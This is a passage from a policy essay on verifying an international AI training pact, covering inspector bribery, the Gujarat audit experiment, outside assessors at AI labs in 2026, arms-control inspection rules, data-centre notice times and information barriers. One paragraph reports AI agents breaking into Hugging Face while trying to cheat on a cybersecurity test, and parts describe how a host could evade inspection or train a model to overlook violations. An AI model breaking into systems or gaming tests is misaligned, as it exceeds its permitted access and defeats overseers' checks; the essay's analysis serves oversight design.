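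A simple version of the bargain shows what an inspectorate can change. Suppose B has carried out a forbidden training run and the inspector has found it. Let S be B's gain from a false clean report, q the chance that someone later exposes the report, L the inspector's loss if that happens, and P the penalty on B. The inspector will want at least qL to cover the risk. B will pay at most S − qP. They can agree on a price only if S − qP is greater than qL, or

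**S > q(L + P)**

In an example with S = 100, L = 50 and P = 250, a 0.2 chance of exposure makes the right-hand side 60, so the deal is worthwhile. The inspector needs at least 10 and B can pay up to 50, so any sum in between leaves both better off. If the chance is 0.4, the right-hand side is 120 and the deal fails, because the inspector needs at least 20 but B's expected penalty equals its whole gain. The break-even chance is one in three. This assumes that both sides know the odds, that neither minds risk for its own sake, and that B keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure wiped out the gain, the break-even chance would fall to one in four.

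The same arithmetic applies to a job offer. At q = 0.2, the job has to be worth more than 10 to the inspector, but it may cost the lab almost nothing because the lab gets an employee's work in return.

Raising P can fail to deter bribery if it also raises S. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) modelled shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. They found that a harsher punishment for the manager also increases the bribe he is willing to offer to escape it, so the harshest possible punishment isn't the best one. In the pact, B's gain from a clean report includes the penalty that an honest report would have brought. Suppose the parties add 50 to the penalty for any forbidden run. P rises to 300, but S rises to 150, because a clean report now saves B another 50. At q = 0.4 the right-hand side is now 140, so a bribe that had stopped paying pays again.

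The larger penalty might still be worthwhile if it deterred B from starting the run. But the parties could avoid the side effect by imposing the extra 50 only for corrupting an inspector, which raises P without changing S.

Kofman and Lawarrée also worked out the best contract for using both internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who are expensive but don't. An AI inspectorate could similarly combine resident inspectors, who know the site, with visitors who occasionally check the residents' work. Unlike the model's external auditors, real visitors can be corrupted, though B would find it hard to bribe officials sent by A.

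### Why second checks matter more than salaries

A good salary and pension help keep an inspector honest by raising L, the amount they stand to lose. This works reasonably well when the inspected party is a factory. But a state that expects a hidden training run to give it a decisive lead in AI has a far larger S, while L can't grow much beyond the value of one person's career or liberty.

Suppose S is 10,000 and P is 25,000, with L still at 50. The deal then fails only if the chance of exposure is above 39.92 per cent. Raising the inspector's potential loss by half, to 75, lowers that threshold only to 39.88 per cent, so salaries make almost no difference here.

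Sixty inspectors at 300,000 dollars each cost 18 million dollars a year. Another 9 million could raise everyone's pay by half, or it could hire thirty more inspectors to repeat half the visits. If a repeat visit catches four false reports in five, repeat visits alone create a 0.4 chance of exposure, which is just enough to make the deal fail. Salaries have to be high enough to attract competent people and keep them out of debt, but beyond that point the money is better spent on repeat visits.

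Repeat visits also help against capture that doesn't involve bribery. Inspectors who have slowly come to trust the lab's engineers may stop asking about some things, and a second team may notice what they miss. A higher L doesn't help in this case, because these inspectors aren't weighing a bribe against a penalty.

For repeat inspections to work, the second team should answer to a different supervisor from the first and preferably come from different countries. The inspectorate should choose which visits to repeat at random, after the first team has filed its report, so that neither that team nor B knows in advance which reports will be checked. The evidence also has to survive until the second visit. A second team can recount chips, but if a training job ended last month, it can examine only the records.

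None of this helps if P is small. If S is 10,000 and L + P is 300, the bribe is worthwhile even when exposure is certain. The other parties have to be willing to penalize B heavily when a false report comes to light, such as by resuming their own large training runs or cutting off B's chip supply.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offer the best available test of these remedies. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The experiment changed this arrangement for about half of them, chosen by lottery, and compared them with the rest.

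The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

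Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that an inspectorate's terms of employment matter more than its ability to find unusually honest people. But the reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one, such as random re-measurement or the central pool, contributed.

If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who files five false ones faces about a two-in-three chance that at least one will be checked. A state hiding one large training run may need only one false report, which would have just a one-in-five chance of being checked at that rate, so an inspectorate would have to repeat a larger share of its visits.

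Other differences matter more when the inspected party is a sovereign state. Gujarat's regulator had legal power over the plants, whereas B can refuse inspectors and leave the pact. Random assignment would therefore have to use a list that B had already accepted, and it would be nearly worthless if B had removed the specialists. The Gujarat researchers, who had no stake in the results, could also measure a chimney a second time. An AI inspectorate will sometimes be unable to repeat a measurement because nothing is left to measure, and every government that pays for it will have a stake in what it finds.

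Central payment carries over fairly well to AI inspection. Both parties could pay a fixed sum into the inspectorate's account a year or two in advance, regardless of what its inspectors find. The host can even supply the money, as long as someone else controls it. Iraq's oil revenue, for example, paid for UNMOVIC through an account that the UN managed. If a displeased government could withhold an annual contribution, the problem that Gujarat's pool removed would return.

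### Rotation

Rotating inspectors limits friendships and gives a lab less reason to cultivate any one of them. It also makes collusion more likely to be discovered, because a successor reads the same files. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, also limits how long they stay at one site.

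The inspectorate loses some knowledge whenever an inspector leaves, and the IAEA's experience in Iran shows how valuable familiarity with a particular plant can be. Staggered terms would reduce the loss. If three resident inspectors each served three years, and one left every year, the team would always include two people who had seen the site before. The newcomer could begin by redoing some of the departing inspector's work without reading the conclusions first. An inspectorate would also need to bar former inspectors, perhaps for two years, from working for a lab they had examined, and to pay them for part of that time so that the best candidates would accept the rule.

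### Outside assessors at AI labs since September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month leaders of several large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they could see or to whom they would report.

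The people doing this work face the same pressures that treaty inspectors would, and some had already felt them that summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two staff of METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The team published its findings, and METR takes no payment for such work, according to its own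 *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The weak point was access, because OpenAI decided how long the investigators could look, and six days gave them little time to follow their own leads.

Since September, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, offices and access to internal systems since October. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the main arrangements using the same four tests.

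| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who limits access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI let the team in | METR took no fee | OpenAI | The investigators published a report |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Anthropic withholds customer data, legal files and model architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
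| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with less access than METR has | Anthropic gives it fewer rights than METR |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves each person | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI decides on each request | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| US and British government institutes | Their governments | Taxpayers | The labs, under voluntary agreements | The institutes |
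| White House accord | The company | Left open | Left open | Left open |

The company chooses the assessor in every case except the government institutes. Gujarat's plants lost both the right to choose and the right to pay, whereas AI labs have given up only the right to pay, and only in part. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a partnership to protect.

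Free use of a lab's models is a smaller problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the tokens (units of model use) for a separate METR study, and that METR used them mostly to analyse data. A treaty inspector shouldn't use B's models to read B's logs, because B could train a model to overlook violations.

Access at OpenAI is well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says their access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo has six people there for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces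 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Employees have their own reasons to be careful about what they tell assessors. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, CNBC reports. Colleagues who believe the two men's account will talk less freely to an assessor, whether or not it is true.

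Outside assessors have gained more freedom to publish their findings, though they had little to begin with. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed in that account. Under terms Anthropic agreed in October, METR needs no approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but a host in breach of a treaty could use the same delay to clear out a data centre.

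Redaction can still remove most of a report's substance. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, under an arrangement that predated Amodei's pledge, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the main conclusions about risk stand but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, and it would apply to treaty inspections too. But a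 lab with something to hide would give the same reason, and readers of the report can't tell whether the reason is genuine.

METR's record is some evidence against the worry that assessors soften their criticism to keep their access. In May METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR much wider access five months later. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, Anthropic wants a reputation for openness, and a state concealing a breach would have much less reason to invite a critic back.

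Small teams also limit what inspectors can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts METR's six people with the resident examiners and rotating staff who supervise large banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. None of the published arrangements includes a second team to repeat the first team's work.

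Government institutes avoid the conflicts of interest that arise when labs pay and choose their inspectors, but they still depend on labs for access. The American institute was relying on voluntary agreements with the labs when it and the British institute first tested a model together in 2024 (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, 2024). Under a treaty, the institutes would also have a further problem, because each belongs to one of the governments that might be colluding with labs.

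A testing pact could still borrow from these pilots. Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Inspectors in B should have both rights, because a pattern of refusals is evidence, and B can't redact it as a trade secret. The assessor should be chosen by lottery rather than by the lab. For now the lottery would have very few names in it, because only a handful of organisations are capable of the work and most of them have already worked with the leading labs.

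## Getting access on the host's territory

Even an inspector whom B has accepted and doesn't pay needs B's help to reach the machines. B issues the visa, clears the aircraft to land, drives the team to the site and opens the doors. B can delay the team at any of these points, by accident or on purpose, and a lab needs only minutes to stop a forbidden training run and move its files. Arms-control treaties attach a deadline or a right to almost every step of a visit, but negotiators designed these for missiles and chemical plants, which are hard to move and can't be deleted as files can.

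### One visit from visa to departure

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for routine inspections, which check the sites that a state has declared.

| Step | What the host controls | What limits the host |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | When to issue it | It must issue two-year, multiple-entry visas within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors |
| Arrival | Which airports the team may use, and the check of its equipment | The team may bring any approved equipment, and must be present when the host examines it |
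| Transport | Vehicles and route | The team must reach the site within a fixed time |
| Escort | Who accompanies the team | The escort may not delay or hinder the work |
| Choice of rooms | Which areas to call sensitive | The inspectors choose what to inspect |
| Interviews | An official sits in and may object to a question | The inspectors may put the question in writing and report any refusal |
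| Photographs and samples | The host's staff normally take them | The inspectors decide what they need, and may send samples to approved laboratories elsewhere |
| Communications | The local network | The team may contact headquarters at any time on its own approved equipment |
| Departure | An official countersigns the preliminary findings | The signature only confirms that the host has seen them |

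The host has 12 hours to bring a routine team from the airport to the site, according to the American Chemical Society, and its briefing there may take another three. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, notes that the inspectors' right to unimpeded access is subject to any facility agreement, which settles the details for a particular plant in advance. A facility agreement for a data centre could list the halls, records and staff positions that inspectors may ask for. That would avoid arguments when inspectors arrive, but B would also know exactly where they would and wouldn't look.

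The right to interview people is the weakest of these rights. An engineer who knows about a second site is unlikely to mention it with a ministry official in the room. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Security Council gave UN inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, even abroad, yet few scientists agreed to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. They had to go on living in Iraq afterwards. An AI inspectorate should still ask for private interviews and choose whom to interview, because it can at least report a refusal.

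A satellite phone would worry B's security staff, but they could limit how fast it can send data. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes. A phone that sends half a megabit a second would need a year to transmit it, but less than three minutes to send 10 megabytes of training code. A slow link therefore protects the model but not the methods used to train it, so B would probably insist on searching whatever inspectors carry out of the code-review room.

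### Short notice between rivals

The missile treaties gave the host less time. Under the INF treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. The inspecting side had to give 16 hours' notice before its team landed, but it named the site only after the team had arrived. The host then had an hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the team there. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required 32 hours' notice, which again did not have to name the site.

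American and Russian teams carried out 328 inspections under New START. Each side knew that the other could treat its inspectors the same way it treated theirs when they visited a few weeks later. The quotas also helped, because they stopped either government from harassing the other with endless visits and made visits routine, so that a visit implied no accusation.

Naming the site late works only if the host has many sites. If B has declared one data centre, it knows where the inspectors are going as soon as they ask to land. With thirty declared sites, B would have to stop work at all of them to protect one.

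New START's inspections ended over routine travel arrangements, specifically flights and visas. Both sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions over Ukraine had closed airspace to its inspectors and made it harder for them to get visas, so only the Americans could travel. American officials denied that sanctions kept Russian inspectors from traveling. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and that June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew.

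Satellites could still count silos and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. In its report on 2024, the State Department was confident only that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale, and thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI pact should exempt inspectors' visas, flights and payments from all present and future sanctions, because the United States and China impose new restrictions on each other often enough to give either one an excuse to block inspections.

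The United States and China have never had such an arrangement. Mint, citing CNN, reports informal talks about letting each country's officials visit the other's nuclear facilities, possibly including American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The Chinese side raised the idea first. These visits would not verify anything, but they would give both governments practice in admitting the other's officials to secret sites.

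### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only the sites that B has declared. For undeclared sites, the chemical convention provides challenge inspections, in which one member asks the OPCW to inspect a suspected site anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. Neither its nationals nor the accuser's may join the inspection team.

The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping one takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of the council's 41 members (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), so an accused state with twenty allies on the council would still have to admit the inspectors. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection alone. The chemical rule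 is better for an AI pact with many members. A pact between two states doesn't need a vote if the state being inspected agrees in advance to a fixed number of demands from the other.

Once an inspection is under way, the timetable gives the host a lot of time. The treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, says the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The host then has up to 36 hours after the landing to bring the team to the site, and the two sides can spend another 72 hours disputing where the perimeter runs. An undeclared site can therefore stay closed for 108 hours after the landing, or 120 hours (five days) after the host is warned. For most declared sites the comparable total is 39 hours: 12 before landing, 24 for the journey and three for the briefing.

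The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. Once at the site, the inspectors can photograph the traffic and look inside departing lorries, under negotiated limits. They may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. These rules would catch someone removing drums of nerve agent, but they could miss an engineer leaving a data centre with a drive in a jacket pocket, and most of the files could be sent out by cable.

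Once the team is inside, it works under managed access, which means entry under negotiated limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the number of rooms inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which rooms. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, and it may not cite national security to conceal a breach.

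Several of these measures would defeat an AI inspection. Logging off the computers protects a chemical company's secrets without hiding its chemistry, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers themselves. An AI pact would need its own list of what B may conceal, such as customers' names, the text of their queries and the details of chip design.

Letting inspectors choose a few rooms would carry over well. Suppose B's 50,000 chips are spread evenly across 40 rooms, and a forbidden run uses 30,000 of them, filling 24 rooms. If the inspectors pick three rooms at random, they have a 94 per cent chance of choosing at least one used by the run, and B keeps the other 37 rooms closed. The method works only if the run is still in progress when the inspectors enter.

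As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, though the United States has openly accused Russia, Iran and others of violating it. The requesting state has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, and it can retaliate with a request of its own. If states are afraid to request inspections, the right to do so doesn't deter much. INF-style quotas avoid part of this problem because A would give no reason for a visit and would lose little by finding nothing. The testing pact could extend these quotas to undeclared buildings, with perhaps four visits a year to any address that A names.

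### American limits on inspectors

Democracies restrict inspectors too. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten US national security interests. The convention allows a state to protect secrets during a challenge inspection, but not to refuse the inspection. The law also forbids the government to send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad, although the convention permits inspectors to do so. The Senate separately required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection of private premises whose owner refuses entry. That condition has better support in the convention, which requires hosts to give the greatest access they can while respecting their constitutions.

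The sample ban was a reasonable precaution, since a foreign laboratory can learn a company's trade secrets from a chemical sample. Congress would surely worry at least as much about the logs and code of American AI labs. If it added similar exceptions to a testing pact, B would copy them, and each side could then refuse the visit that mattered most. A ban on exporting records would be tolerable if inspectors could analyse them in the host country, on equipment that both sides trusted. The presidential veto has no such remedy, so the negotiators would have to settle it before either side ratified.

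### When the host openly obstructs

Iraq had no legal right to obstruct inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, but it did so repeatedly. In June 1991 inspectors tried to stop a convoy carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and Iraq later had to give up the equipment. That September another team found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in Baghdad. Iraqi officials seized one set. When the inspectors refused to surrender a second, the Iraqis held them in a car park for four days. The inspectors used satellite phones to describe their situation to journalists around the world. Iraq let them leave with the documents after the Security Council threatened to act.

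By 1997 Iraq's methods had become less dramatic. A procedure agreed in 1996 let Iraq call a site sensitive, make the inspectors wait for a senior official, and admit only four of them at first. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside one of these sites filmed guards burning papers and tipping the ash into a river. The same month, aboard a UN helicopter, an Iraqi officer manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside a site due for inspection. Diane Seaman, an American inspector, had more success when she entered a laboratory through the back door and caught men hurrying out with cases of records.

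The Security Council's support was weakening by then. In June 1997 it unanimously demanded immediate access for the inspectors, but in October five members, including China, France and Russia, abstained when it threatened travel bans on Iraqi officials. Iraq then closed its presidential compounds. In February 1998 Kofi Annan negotiated access to eight of them, on condition that diplomats accompany the inspectors. The inspectors found nothing there that spring, but Iraq had had months to empty the sites. Iraq ended all cooperation that autumn and, after a brief reversal, the December air strikes followed.

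Iraq's delays were themselves evidence, and burning paper makes smoke, but a lab in B could delete its logs during a two-hour argument about safety passes without anyone outside seeing. It would therefore be sensible for a pact to treat the delay itself as a violation. For instance, A might gain an immediate extra inspection if inspectors have waited at a declared site for more than an hour, and might be free to suspend its own obligations after a day. The pact couldn't rely on a Security Council resolution, because the United States and China can each veto one.

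### American auditors in China

American inspectors already examine sensitive records in China. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities obstructed its inspections of Chinese audit firms. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in the affected companies' shares after three years of obstruction, and it later shortened the period to two years. About 200 companies, together worth $1 trillion to $2 trillion, stood to lose access to American markets, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

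In August 2022, China signed a protocol with the United States on inspecting China-based audit firms. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three conditions. The Americans choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials. They see complete working papers and keep what they need. They also question the auditors' staff directly, and Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* adds that they can bring their own stenographers. The main concession to China is that inspectors may read "restricted data", including personal details, but not take it away.

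The PCAOB (2022) then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and deliberately picked some that China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit. They set deadlines for documents halfway through and at the end to test whether China would release them, and China met both.

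The results suggest the access was real. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. If the host had been steering inspectors towards clean files, they would have found fewer than seven deficient audits out of eight. Access has also led to penalties. In 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong audit firm and its only partner over their work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

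But the PCAOB was judging its own success, and both governments wanted to avoid a mass delisting. Some of the most sensitive companies also left. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned firms, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw their shares from the New York Stock Exchange, giving commercial reasons. B could respond to a testing pact in the same way, by moving its most secret AI work from labs covered by the pact to an army institute outside it.

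The arrangement has lasted four years. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first such visit to the mainland by a head of the board. He also met China's securities regulator and a vice finance minister. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Washington is examining the agreement more closely again.

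The most useful terms for an AI pact are the inspectors' sole choice of files and the view-only rule. The pressure that secured them is harder to reproduce, because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and the United States could cut them off from it without giving up anything comparable or admitting Chinese inspectors in return. Access to advanced chips might put similar pressure on Chinese labs, but China would ask to inspect American labs as well, and it has less to offer them.

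### Checks on exported goods

American officials also visit Chinese buyers of sensitive technology to check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks are more like counting chips than an audit is. Under a 2004 understanding, the US Commerce Department arranges them through China's commerce ministry, whose officials accompany the visitors. The ministry therefore controls the schedule, and for years many checks happened late or not at all.

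In February 2022 the Commerce Department put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List, which makes trade with them harder, because the department had been unable to check them. That October it adopted a policy that if a government prevents a check on a buyer for 60 days, the buyer goes on the Unverified List. After another 60 days the buyer can go on the Entity List, which cuts it off from much American technology. Chinese cooperation improved quickly, and in December the department removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

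The deadline worked because the penalty fell on the company that wanted the goods, giving it a reason to press its own ministry. But two months is still long enough for a buyer who has resold a thousand servers to borrow others. Checking serial numbers against the sales records would expose this. The checks also cover only whether a buyer has the goods, not how it uses them from day to day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests tracking AI chips by adapting Blue Lantern, a similar American programme that checks arms exports before the State Department licenses them, before shipment and after delivery.

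### How much notice a data centre can have

Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces. Inspectors therefore have to see a job while it is running or find a reliable record of it. How much notice they can give B before a check depends on how quickly B could change what they will look at.

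An operator can stop a training run in seconds and restart it later from its last saved copy. For a trillion-parameter model, that copy takes up about 14 terabytes, because it includes the training process's working data. A cable carrying 400 gigabits a second would move it to another site in under five minutes. Every deadline in the missile and chemical treaties leaves an operator ample time to stop a run and move the copy.

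Chips are slower to move. Suppose B has 25 pairs of technicians, and each pair needs an hour to disconnect and load a server with eight chips, so together they remove 200 chips an hour. They could hide 3,200 chips in INF's 16 hours, 6,400 in New START's 32 hours, and 24,000 in the five days possible at an undeclared site in a chemical challenge inspection. Those 24,000 chips are most of what a three-month forbidden run needs. A larger workforce would be faster, but a queue of lorries might show up on satellite pictures.

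Inspectors can learn from the cables between racks which chips could work together on one run. Re-laying those cables takes days or weeks, but an engineer can connect or isolate a group of chips in software within minutes. Substations and cooling plants take months to build. They limit what a site could ever do, and B can't easily disguise them.

| What inspectors check | How fast B could change it | Longest useful notice |
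|---|---|---|
| Jobs now running | Seconds | None |
| Logs, code and model files | Minutes | None, unless inspectors already hold copies or fingerprints |
| Account of a particular employee | An hour to send the person away, a day to rehearse | Name the person on arrival |
| Number of chips | About 200 an hour in the example | Five hours to detect 1,000 extra chips, a day to detect 5,000 |
| Cables between racks | Days to weeks | A day or two |
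| Power supply and cooling | Months | Several weeks |

Even a little notice makes running jobs much harder to find. A forbidden run on 30,000 chips takes about 96 days. If inspectors make ten three-day visits a year and B always has an hour's warning, B can pause the run for each visit and finish about nine days late. If inspectors could instead appear in the hall without warning at ten random moments in the year, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one fell during the run. They would also need measurements that let them recognise the run.

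Inspectors can't fly in from another country without warning, so those who check running jobs have to be there already. American monitors lived outside the missile plant at Votkinsk for this reason. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. It argues that governments could do this now, without new hardware. That is probably right about access, but few governments would let a rival's officials read their best lab's messages. A more modest request would be to let inspectors enter the data halls and view the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips.

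Cameras are another option. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research says that inspectors could count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. A camera can show that nobody has removed a server, but not what the server is computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* predicts that data centre inspections will not be able to detect forbidden training runs until chips log their own activity.

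For the testing pact, short visits with a day's notice are enough to check the power supply and cabling and to count the chips roughly. Monitoring running jobs requires resident inspectors or devices that record continuously. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night takes about ten people per site, allowing for shifts and leave, so ten data centres would need about a hundred. Resident inspectors would also be the most likely to make friends with the lab's engineers.

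## Measuring with equipment that neither side can rig

A device could monitor B's chips day and night, without the risk of a human inspector becoming friendly with B's engineers. But each side has reason to distrust a device built by the other. B fears that A would use its device to spy, which is reasonable given that American agencies reportedly hid listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera system in Iraq. If B builds the device, A fears that it will give false readings, such as showing customer traffic during a forbidden training run.

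Arms-control engineers use "authentication" for the inspectors' assurance that a measuring device gives true readings, and "certification" for the host's assurance that the device leaks no secrets and does no harm.

Authentication and certification are each easy to get without the other, but each side has grounds to distrust a device that the other has been alone with. A could authenticate a device by building it at home, guarding it on site and taking it back afterwards for tests, but B would then have to let a foreign computer leave the country after months beside its best lab's models. B could certify a device by building it itself, or by taking A's device apart in private, but A wouldn't know what B had changed.

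### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, and the first stages of the two looked alike. The Votkinsk plant shipped its SS-25s in closed canisters, and the American inspectors who lived outside the gate from July 1988 had to make sure that none held an SS-20. They could measure and weigh what came out, but look inside only eight canisters a year. For the others, the treaty let them install a scanner.

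The Americans built this machine, CargoScan, and operated it themselves. It X-rayed part of the missile through the canister wall. The two governments had agreed on procedures in December 1989, but when the machine was ready early the next year, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to run it. They seem to have worried that it could record more of the missile than the treaty allowed. In March 1990 the plant sent out missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The United States protested, the two sides settled the remaining details within weeks, and scanning began.

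During the dispute, the monitors couldn't tell whether the plant was protecting the design of a legal missile or hiding a banned one. Certification has this weakness in general, because a host with something to hide can always raise a security objection. An AI pact should therefore settle every technical detail before the device arrives, including what data it stores and who may erase that data.

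CargoScan was also an easy case because it examined one part of one object at a time, and Soviet escorts could stand next to it. A monitor on B's network cables would have access to everything the lab sends, and the data would move far too fast for an escort to follow.

### Information barriers

Even a partial X-ray image would reveal too much about a nuclear warhead. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to let the agency's inspectors check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons were made. Their solution was an information barrier, a sealed computer that sits between the detector and the inspector and reduces a secret measurement to a simple answer.

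The host places a closed container in front of the detectors, which pick up its gamma rays and neutrons. The computer works out whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. It shows a green or red light for each question and keeps no record of the measurement. If anyone opens the cabinet, the power cuts out. Inspectors can test the system on unclassified samples whose contents they know, and they may see the full readings for those samples.

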